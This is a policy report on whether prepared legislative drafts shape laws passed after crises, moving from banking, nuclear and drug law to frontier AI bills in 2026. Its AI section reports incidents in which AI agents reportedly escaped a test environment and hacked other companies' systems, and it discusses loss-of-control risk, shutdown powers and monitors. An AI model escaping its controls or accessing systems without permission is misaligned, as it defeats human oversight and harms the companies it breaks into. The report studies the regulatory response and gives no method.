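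Proposals to regulate privately negotiated derivatives already existed. Members of Congress had introduced bills in 1994, and in May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, under Brooksley Born, had published a paper asking whether these contracts needed new rules. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC objected publicly. In October, a few weeks after the rescue, Congress barred the commission from issuing such rules for about six months. In December 2000 it passed a law that put most of these derivatives beyond regulators' reach. Congress did not regulate them comprehensively until the Dodd-Frank Act.

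Readiness does not easily explain the difference between 1998 and 2010, since bills existed before both crises. Born's paper consisted mostly of questions, but even a full draft would have faced opposition from three of the government's most respected financial authorities. The rescue also confined the losses to investors and banks, so few voters had lost anything, and supporters of the existing system could argue that it had worked.

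The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 frightened far more people, and within a month support for building more nuclear plants fell from 57 to 46 percent. *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (Kahn, 2007) lists some of the House votes that followed. On 18 June, 82 days after the accident, members voted 235 to 147 against blocking new operating licences in states without an approved emergency plan. In November they rejected a six-month moratorium on construction permits by 254 to 135, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already imposed one. They also voted down an amendment to end the Clinch River breeder reactor, which President Carter had been trying to stop for three years.

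At least the last of these proposals was therefore older than the accident. The House did approve less restrictive measures. It voted 217 to 161 to make the commission report which reactors met specific safety rules, and 350 to 10 to spend another $5 million on training inspectors. In these votes, members supported more information and training but rejected anything that might stop or delay a plant. Because the commission could change its own rules, they had a respectable reason to leave the rest to it.

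These examples and the Washington collision show that shocks can occur in the same fields, with proposals ready, and produce no comparable law for years. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* goes further, calling it nearly impossible to predict which events will lead Congress to act. That may be too pessimistic, since resistance inside the government might be a warning sign. There was an organised opponent inside the government in 1998, and the Pentagon withdrew its support for the aviation bill in 2026. But we know this in hindsight, and the Defense Department also had reasons to resist in 1958.

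### How often crises lead to laws

Romano's paper has the most direct count for finance. She took 25 important banking laws from a list compiled by the FDIC and classed a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during a banking crisis or within two years after the crisis ended. Ten laws qualified, and each of the three crises since 1927 produced at least two. Her crisis periods cover 21 of the 84 years up to 2010, so Congress passed important banking laws about twice as often per year in those periods as outside them. Statistical tests indicated that this clustering was unlikely to be due to chance.

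The result depends a good deal on how Romano defined a crisis. Six of the ten laws belong to the savings and loan crisis, when many American mortgage lenders failed. She dates that crisis from 1984 to 1991. With the two extra years, any banking law passed in that decade counts as crisis-driven, whatever prompted it. She also says that the association does not prove that crises caused the laws.

In *Financial Crises and Legislation* (2022), Ohlrogge tested the common claim that Congress passes major financial laws only when a crisis occurs. He ranked laws by how often later sources cite them, much as a search engine ranks pages. The claim fitted securities laws well but banking laws far less well. The securities finding agrees with Banner's *What Causes New Securities Regulation?* (1997), a history that Romano cites.

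Ohlrogge and Romano disagree less than they seem to. A crisis may nearly always lead to a banking law, even though most banking laws, including 15 of the 25 on Romano's list, pass in years without one. A crisis therefore improves the odds for someone with a draft on banking, but it is not the only opportunity.

Studies outside finance find a weaker connection. Kahn examined 15 votes in the House of Representatives after five disasters, including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill. On average, members were less likely to support bills related to the disasters than other environmental bills in the same year. Liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to show the opposite pattern.

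Kahn's study is good evidence that a disaster does not make legislators vote for whatever bill is connected to it, but it does not show that disasters make them hostile to regulation. Reformers may propose tougher bills after an accident, and these would attract fewer votes than the routine bills Kahn used for comparison. He acknowledges that his method does not model this. The votes he studied also came from a campaign group's list of key environmental votes, which left out uncontroversial measures such as money for inspectors.

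Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021), in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, studied 85 countries whose governments had scored their own progress on 22 activities that reduce disaster risk. They compared changes in those scores with the number of floods, storms and other natural disasters each country had recently suffered, and with the deaths, losses and people affected, relative to its own past. They found almost no relationship, and the slight one they did find was negative. The scores cover plans and education as well as laws, and governments may have overrated their own progress. Still, the result makes it hard to believe that more suffering regularly produces more reform.

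Nobody seems to have measured what share of a typical crisis law existed before the crisis. The nearest evidence is a history of seven laws. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* found that policy entrepreneurs rarely get their ideas enacted without substantial changes, which conflicts with Romano's description of crisis laws as ready-made solutions. The ten laws here mostly support the article's finding, since only Sarbanes's bill and part of Awalt and Wyatt's work passed nearly intact. Romano's description fits the central ideas better, such as a single aviation agency or proof of efficacy, which usually predated the crisis.

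### Why these cases exaggerate the value of a draft

Most of the eight cases are well known because an important law followed, so they may make preparation look more effective than it is. Suppose a draft was ready in nine out of ten crises that led to a law. If one was also ready in nine out of ten crises that did not, having a draft would not have made a law more likely. This is possible on Kingdon's account, in which specialists produce proposals constantly, whether or not anyone wants them.

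Historians unintentionally add to the problem. They search for the origins of famous laws, and a determined search will usually find an earlier memo or bill that resembles the result. Far fewer people look for the drafts that were available after Long-Term Capital Management's rescue, and fewer still look for those available after forgotten accidents.

Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) acknowledge making a similar choice in *Recalibrating risk*. Their book covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes that were typically followed by some regulatory change, because they wanted to know how regulation changed, not whether it would. They point out that some disasters, perhaps including Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy, produce no significant reform, and that Congress created a programme against acid rain in 1990 without a preceding crisis.

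The War Department's bill reduces the bias only a little. It lost, but a law on the same subject followed within a year, so this case also comes from a crisis that led to legislation. Comparing the same bill before and after a shock, as is possible for 1962 and 2002, helps more, but it shows only what the shock added. Measuring what the draft added would require similar shocks with and without a prepared draft. The closest example casts doubt on the value of preparing one. Copeland wrote his separate bill on new drugs only after the poisonings, and the Senate passed it without debate in May 1938.

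Seven of the eight cases also come from the US Congress, where a committee chairman, either chamber or the president can hold up a bill for years. This helps to explain why so many unfinished drafts were available when disaster struck. A parliamentary government with a secure majority can often pass its bill without waiting for an accident, so a stock of drafts might matter less to such a government. The eighth case, the Chernobyl treaties, was negotiated by consensus, which is not how any national parliament works. INET's *How Well Does Financial Reg Work*, which summarises a study of 200 years of corporate scandals, reports that the order in which scandals and regulation occur differs systematically between countries.

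Eight chosen cases can still disprove a general claim, for example that a finished bill is sure to pass. But measuring how much a draft improves the odds of passage would require a list of all the serious accidents and failures in a field, including those that led to no new law, with the bills that were available each time.

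## Frontier AI: which drafts were ready in 2026 and what the year's incidents produced

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that by the end of September Anthropic had also disclosed that its agents had hacked other companies. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that none of the disclosed incidents caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The incidents were warning shots, and they drew enough attention to count as focusing events too.

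Legislators already had texts to work from. California and New York had enacted frontier AI laws in 2025, and two members of the House, one from each party, published a 269-page federal draft on 4 June 2026. But by early December Congress had not passed a frontier safety law. The most prominent federal response was a one-page voluntary accord, which the head of Meta reportedly drafted in about a week.

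### What the states had already written

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law failed when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic judged after some amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and asked several academics to help work out an alternative.

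Their June 2025 report recommended that companies publish their safety practices, that outsiders check them and that governments collect reports of serious incidents. Wiener rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow much of this advice. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report critical incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits or let the state block a model. California passed the law without a disaster, by reducing a defeated draft to one the governor would accept.

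New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a bill by the Democrats Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Like SB 53, it requires safety plans and incident reports. It takes effect in January 2027. Illinois also had a frontier safety law, SB 315, by September 2026, when *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) listed the state laws that a federal bill would replace.

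Independent verification, which became central to the federal bills, was also familiar in California. SB 813 deals with private bodies that would verify AI systems, and AB 1405 with the people who audit them. Legislators introduced both in early 2025, so neither began as a response to the 2026 incidents.

Republicans wrote drafts too. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, a former Google salesman, proposed HB 286, which would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader, calling HB 286 "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill died in the Senate. Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary that June with 69.5 percent of the vote and plans to reintroduce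 the bill in the next session.

### The federal draft of June 2026

The federal argument before July 2026 was mostly about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state ones. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Donald Trump's executive order of December 2025 then directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and a White House framework of March 2026 sought a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

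Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, tried to combine safety rules with preemption of state laws. On 4 June they released the draft Great American AI Act to gather comments before introducing a bill (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers would have had to publish assessments of their models' risks and pay a licensed outside organisation to audit them. In return, the draft would have put a three-year block on state laws about how companies build AI models.

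Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported the draft, but the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. The draft was much more complete than the Treasury's 2008 memo or Warren's 2007 article. It had sponsors from both parties, but not the support of either party as a whole.

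Other proposals were less developed or more ambitious. Anthropic published a framework for federal rules in June 2026, but not a bill. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025. Under the treaty, governments would cap the computing power used to train a model and verify one another's compliance. No government backed the draft when it appeared.

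### The bill introduced in the week of the news

The June draft was split into separate bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with the same four colleagues.

News of OpenAI's escaped agents had broken that week. In a statement of support quoted in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The incident did not produce the bill, because the plan and much of the content were already at least seven weeks old.

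Some of the federal bill's wording was older still, and almost certainly came from California's SB 53, directly or through another bill. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in its text of 22 July, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One such incident would be a model acting without meaningful human oversight and doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. SB 53 has the same thresholds and nearly the same list of crimes, including a reference to theft by false pretense, and two drafters are unlikely to have chosen such details independently.

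The FRONTIER Act would apply to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, and its duties grow with the size of the company. A "large" developer, one that has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds rise to $5 billion taken in and $10 billion spent. A licensed verifier would also judge whether such a company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This second check matters because an ordinary audit could find a company in perfect compliance with a weak plan.

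The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Covering internal use matters because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident seems to fit the July incident especially well. SB 53 counts loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in. But the Act's text is from the same week as the news, and the change may predate it.

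The preemption clause in the June version covered state laws on how companies build models in general, while the July clause covered only state laws on catastrophic risk. Rep. Lori Trahan's office attributes the narrowing to criticism from the campaign group Public Knowledge, which then backed the bill. Encode AI, another campaign group, called the new text "meaningfully better" in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. Fathom, which promotes independent verification, also welcomed it. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the remaining preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers.

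Despite the news, the bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September, and Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November. None of the eleven companion bills had reached the House floor either. Saxena reported that Obernolte told a broadband industry conference, "It is a frustratingly slow process."

### The White House accord

The White House at first dealt with the companies in private. In early August it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to end confusion over how the government would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that officials did not publish the resulting rules, which annoyed smaller developers.

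The public accord of 29 September had a different origin, a conversation about AI regulation between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson. They had sat next to each other the week before at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles the industry could agree on, and sent a draft to other executives. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) relies on one unnamed source for its account of the dinner. *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (NDTV, 2026) adds that Huang helped to bring in the other companies.

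Trump signed the accord with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but did not sign. Companies that join commit themselves to four things:

- internal controls on what their models can do
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

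One provision of the accord clearly reflects the year's incidents. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the controls should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. The accord also provides for outside auditors, an idea already in the June draft, which would have made them compulsory. Zuckerberg may not have taken the idea from that draft, because it was common by then. The accord left out the parts of the House draft that would have made outside audits hard to evade, including licences for auditors and a government power to stop a model.

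Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. It says that its measures could later become law, and the White House has followed it up. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a new White House body, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the companies comply, the accord will have led to outside audits sooner than the FRONTIER Act could have, which allowed a year after enactment. The companies would still choose their own auditors, with no common method of testing.

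The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI. The two governments can use it to discuss incidents, but it is not a treaty and sets no limits on developers.

### What the companies endorsed

Industry leaders were unusually willing to ask for regulation that autumn. OpenAI called for mandatory federal rules in September, and the letter "Pacing the Frontier" made the speed of AI development central to the debate. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote that month that he was glad the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he highlighted a suggestion to place independent monitors inside the companies.

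Such statements made it harder for opponents to call regulation an attack on the industry, but they did not endorse any one bill. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that it was unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

By early November, Anthropic had privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. It would require testing, public safety plans, whistleblower protection and regular reviews by outside evaluators. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of a listed kind would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Anthropic had set out the ideas behind these requirements in June, before its own incidents became public.

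The draft is much more cautious about stopping a model. Only the Commerce Department could seek an order to do so, and it would need a federal judge in Washington to approve it. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The cause would have to be a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but a hearing takes time, and the July agents had got into another company's systems before anyone stopped them. The bill would also override some state laws.

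The wider technology industry most wanted federal preemption of state AI laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is tax revenue from faster AI adoption, which the group itself predicts, so the figure is not strong evidence.

### Stricter bills after the election

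Several new federal proposals appeared after the incidents. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until a new agency existed. Crowell & Moring also list two bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, one by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, and the other by Trahan. These two bills respond most directly to the incidents because they deal with the kind of harm that had occurred.

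The elections of 3 November changed the bargaining. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The poll does not show how much of this was fear of rogue agents and how much was anger about electricity prices and construction. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres.

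On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, so the bill may have lost its Republican co-author.

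The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah outlined the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs and Beyer both pointed to the recent incidents. Schiff followed with the MONITOR Act about two weeks later.

| Text | Author | Written before the incidents? | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
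|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Wiener (D) | Yes | None | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Mostly, in the June draft | Emergency order by the commerce secretary | In committee |
| White House accord | Zuckerberg, reportedly | No | None | Signed; voluntary |
| Anthropic's bill | Anthropic | Its framework was | Court order at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |
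| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (D) | Partly | Government may block dangerous models | Summary published in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | No public text | Commerce secretary may block release | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | No public text | No release without approval | Introduced |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three new bills. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any use, even internal, while the other two bills rely on outside verifiers. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, as in the Hugging Face case. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill's main weakness is that most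 of its rules would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

Comparing the June draft with these texts gives the best available estimate of what the incidents changed. The June draft already included incident reports and outside audits. Evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's actions and limits on the pace of development were not prominent in the federal drafts before July, and they address dangers that the incidents made easier to imagine. The companies' own warnings probably also contributed, since the companies had suggested monitors inside the laboratories and raised the question of pace. The retreat on preemption was due more to state legislators, campaign groups and the election. It began in the 22 July version, too soon for the incident to have had much influence.

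### What Congress was closest to passing

In early December the AI measures with the best chance of quick passage were tighter export controls, which had nothing to do with escaped agents. The push for them followed a scandal over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a customer suspected of supplying restricted chips to China. Lawmakers wanted to attach the controls to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, and both Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, were in favour. Like the aviation and banking drafts, the bills they could draw on were ready before the scandal. One of them, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025.

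The safety bills had no such vehicle. Like the ROTOR and ALERT Acts on aviation, they will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system malfunctions. The next drafts may therefore have more organised support than Obernolte and Trahan had in June.

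Trump remains the main obstacle. He has encouraged the industry to police itself and resists anything that might slow it down. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the other two new bills have none.

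## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI and which do not

Congress had a detailed draft on frontier AI seven weeks before news of OpenAI's escaped agents broke in July 2026, yet it had passed no safety law by early December. Writers on AI policy still recommend preparing more drafts and starting earlier. They rely on some of the cases covered in this report, including Chernobyl and the bank rescue of 2008. Part of their advice holds up well, but part depends on things older industries had and AI lacks, such as an experienced regulator and agreed safety tests.

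### The case for preparing

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank Chatham House, argues that in normal times the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty. It also argues that China cannot accept inspectors who would need access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Binding agreement may therefore become possible only after a crisis. The report calls preparing for a crisis "explicitly second-best" to agreement beforehand.

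The evidence comes from the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry attack and the COVID-19 pandemic. In the financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to act, every major economy was losing money at once, and experts understood how the losses spread. In the pandemic, the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice, governments disputed where the virus came from, and rich countries secured vaccines for themselves first. The comparison is useful, but it cannot show which advantage mattered most, because governments had nearly all of them in the financial crisis and very few in the pandemic.

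Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft treaties now, with the core duties fixed and other parts that negotiators can adapt to the crisis. Governments would also agree on "red lines", unacceptable risks that would trigger a response if they appeared. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models, would have a formal role in emergencies, and national governments would have emergency powers with defined triggers and judicial limits. Wilkinson and colleagues cite as one precedent the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases and existed in draft years before governments agreed to it. But that agreement came from long negotiations, not a sudden disaster, so it is better evidence that a draft can wait for political support than that a crisis will create that support.

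In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm makes the domestic version of the argument, claiming that the content of crisis laws depends almost entirely on which proposals are already written, which relationships already exist and who is already trusted. The post advises campaigners to get to know legislative staff, circulate proposals short enough to anchor a negotiation, and explain the problem clearly before a crisis hits.

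"Almost entirely" is too strong, because Congress devised the safety rule for new drugs after the poisonings of 1937. The emphasis on relationships is better supported. Awalt and Wyatt's banking drafts became law in 1933 largely because officials who knew about them were in the room. But gabsherm acknowledges that the laws in the post's examples came from relationships inside government, so they are little evidence of what outside campaigners can achieve. Elizabeth Warren's consumer bureau is an encouraging case for them.

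A crisis seems more likely to lead to a treaty when five conditions hold: an institution can already bring governments together, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, and somebody has a workable remedy. Chernobyl met all five, at least for the treaties on warning and assistance. So did the damage to the ozone layer. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, when a UN body was already running negotiations and the chemical company DuPont was developing substitutes, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. Three Mile Island harmed no other country and led to no treaty. Advocates can work on the institution and the remedy in advance, but they can't control what goes wrong or which countries it harms.

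### A finished bill that is still not in force

The best example from outside the four fields of a law drafted before the crisis is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. In 2018 Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, co-chaired by an independent senator and a Republican congressman. The commission published 82 recommendations in March 2020. Four months later its staff turned many of them into bills in *Legislative Proposals* (2020), including a complete bill on incident reporting. That December, investigators discovered that hackers had used updates to SolarWinds software to enter government and company networks. The example is stronger than gabsherm's post suggests, because the post cites only the recommendations and not the full bill.

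The staff's bill would have required designated operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours. The Act has the same deadline and recipient, and also requires ransom payments to be reported within 24 hours. The shared deadline is weak evidence of influence, because European data protection law already gave companies 72 hours to report a breach. The commission's political role is better evidence. Inside Cybersecurity's *House Homeland Security circulates incident reporting draft for feedback* reported that the commission's leaders were preparing their own bill while a House committee worked on another. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Time for a National Cyber Incident Disclosure Requirement* called the commission's recommendations a "commendable starting point",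 so the idea had support beyond the party then in power.

Even with those advantages, the law was slow to pass. In 2021 lawmakers were working on at least three texts, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. One Senate committee wanted reports within 24 hours, while another wanted CISA to choose a deadline between 72 and 168 hours. President Biden signed the Act on 15 March 2022. That was 15 months after the discovery of the SolarWinds hack and 10 months after a ransomware attack shut the Colonial fuel pipeline, but only 19 days after Russia invaded Ukraine. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) notes that the invasion made the need for reporting seem more urgent.

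After the Act was signed, CISA had to write the detailed rule before the duty could take effect. Companies objected that its 2024 proposal covered too many firms, would flood the agency with trivial reports and overlapped with other rules (Mondaq, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*). CISA estimated that the rule would apply to about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*). The agency missed the autumn 2025 deadline and two later target dates. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reported on 10 November that the rule was still awaiting White House review. More than four and a half years after the signing, nobody had been required to file a report under the Act.

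The 2020 draft had the same weakness. It let the homeland security secretary decide which companies had to report and which incidents counted, and those became the most disputed questions. CSC 2.0 (2024), the commission's successor, lists the Act as legislative progress, and gabsherm reports that about 80 percent of the commission's recommendations were carried out within five years. Such counts can include a law that has not yet changed what any company must do.

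### Objections and replies

A warning shot may not persuade anyone, because people can dispute its cause. They disputed the origin of COVID-19 for years, and a company whose model causes harm can blame a careless customer or a badly designed test. Even a clear cause may not lead to binding rules. OpenAI's agents plainly broke into Hugging Face, and the main federal response was voluntary. Still, writing a draft takes little effort compared with the harm a disaster does, and lawmakers can reuse work done after a minor incident. The guidelines written after Three Mile Island became part of the treaties after Chernobyl.

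AI may also change so fast that a draft goes out of date. The FRONTIER Act covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing, so it will miss dangerous ones if developers learn to build them with less. Congress could let an agency choose the amount, but the cyber law shows how long that can take. It would be better to put starting values in the statute and let the agency revise them. gabsherm argues that the speed of change is a reason to prepare, because a coalition that loses one vote may not face the same problem when it tries again. But keeping the draft current takes permanent staff.

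Companies can afford staff to draft bills more easily than campaigners can. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal AI lobbyists, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite a report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels grew by over 50 percent in four years, to $175 million. Competition between prepared drafts therefore favours the industry, and Mark Zuckerberg's part in the White House accord suggests how easily it can win. But companies would keep drafting even if everyone else stopped. In 2002 Congress had an alternative to the bill the accounting profession preferred only because Paul Sarbanes had finished one. The industry's advantage is a good argument for paying public bodies to write and publish drafts, as the Solarium Commission did.

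Haste can also entrench a bad design in law. gabsherm cites the Patriot Act as another example of preparation, because surveillance proposals that had lacked political support passed within weeks of the September 11 attacks. Anyone who thinks those powers went too far will see it as a warning. Early drafting helps only if critics examine the text before the crisis. Hardly anyone did this with the ideas behind Sarbanes-Oxley. Obernolte and Trahan invited criticism of their AI draft and changed it in response.

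Partisanship may close the opportunity altogether. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studied AI laws in American states between 2019 and 2022, when the parties often cooperated. Neither party had a settled position on AI, so sponsors could attach a bill to whichever existing policy field was least divided, a tactic the paper calls "subsystem shopping". The paper names four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which field the issue ends up in. Cooperation later weakened as lobbying became better organised and legislators moved to stronger rules.

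The study explains the early cooperation better than the later decline. Its survey drew responses from 129 legislative offices, about 2 percent of those invited, in late 2021 and early 2022, and its case studies cover only bills that passed. The federal evidence from 2026 is mixed. Republicans co-sponsored both the June draft and the SAFE AI Act, and the White House helped defeat a Republican's bill in Utah, so the dispute also divides Republicans. If Jacobson and colleagues are right about policy tools, a duty to report incidents should keep bipartisan support longer than a power to block models. It might also help sponsors to present the duty as cybersecurity, where Congress has already accepted one like it.

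Rivalry between the United States and China is a more serious obstacle to treaties. Governments agreed to the Chernobyl treaties despite a similar rivalry, but those treaties did not provide for inspections. Hiding a reactor accident gave no government a lasting military advantage, whereas hiding what a new model can do might. An agreement to warn each other of AI accidents therefore seems possible, perhaps through the dialogue the two countries announced in September 2026. A limit on computing power is much less likely, because each side would have to verify that the other was complying.

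### Four differences that weaken the historical lessons

Investigators traced the elixir deaths to one solvent and the fallout over Sweden to one reactor. An AI failure may involve the model, the company that deployed it, a user and an attacker, and most of the evidence is on private computers. This weakens Birkland's lesson that a clear cause strengthens whoever has been warning about it. The cause is easier to trace for a break-in, which leaves records, than for a market crash in which several companies' systems reacted to one another.

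AI also has no regulator as experienced as the FDA was in 1938 or the comptroller's office was in 1933, when Congress could pass fairly general provisions and rely on officials who knew the industry. The main American testing body for AI has changed its name and, according to gabsherm, works under a narrower mission. Wilkinson and colleagues write that Britain committed £100 million over two years to its AI institute, which they say is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. A draft AI law therefore also has to provide for the agency's staff and budget. Otherwise the law will depend on outside auditors paid by the companies, an arrangement that failed at Enron.

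The drug law of 1962 could require controlled trials because researchers already knew how to run them. Nobody has an equally accepted test that shows a frontier model is safe. That weakens the most attractive lesson from medicine, which is to make companies prove safety before they sell. Without an agreed test, regulators would have to block nearly every powerful model or accept whatever evidence a company offered. Reporting duties are less affected, because an agency can record that a model entered someone else's network without agreeing on how to measure its safety.

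Finally, lawmakers in the older industries could still improve the rules after a disaster. Congress waited 24 years to add proof of efficacy to the drug law of 1938, and governments took eight years after Chernobyl to agree on a convention on reactor safety. People died because of those delays, but lawmakers could try again. Some AI researchers think the first major failure could be irreversible, for example if people lost control of a system and could not regain it, while others consider this very unlikely. If the first group is right, legislators cannot count on repairing an incomplete law later, and governments cannot safely wait for the crisis that Wilkinson and colleagues expect to make a treaty possible. Gradual repair is still reasonable for hacking or fraud, which will probably happen many times.

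### A worked example: reporting serious AI incidents

State laws and the main federal bills already contain reporting duties, but their details differ. The table adapts the Solarium staff's bill to AI, with illustrative numbers.

| Element | Solarium staff's bill, 2020 | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident that caused a loss of data or disrupted services, or a suspected attack by another state | A model enters a system without permission, escapes its controls, or contributes to death, serious injury or major damage, even during a test; or the developer shuts it down to prevent this |
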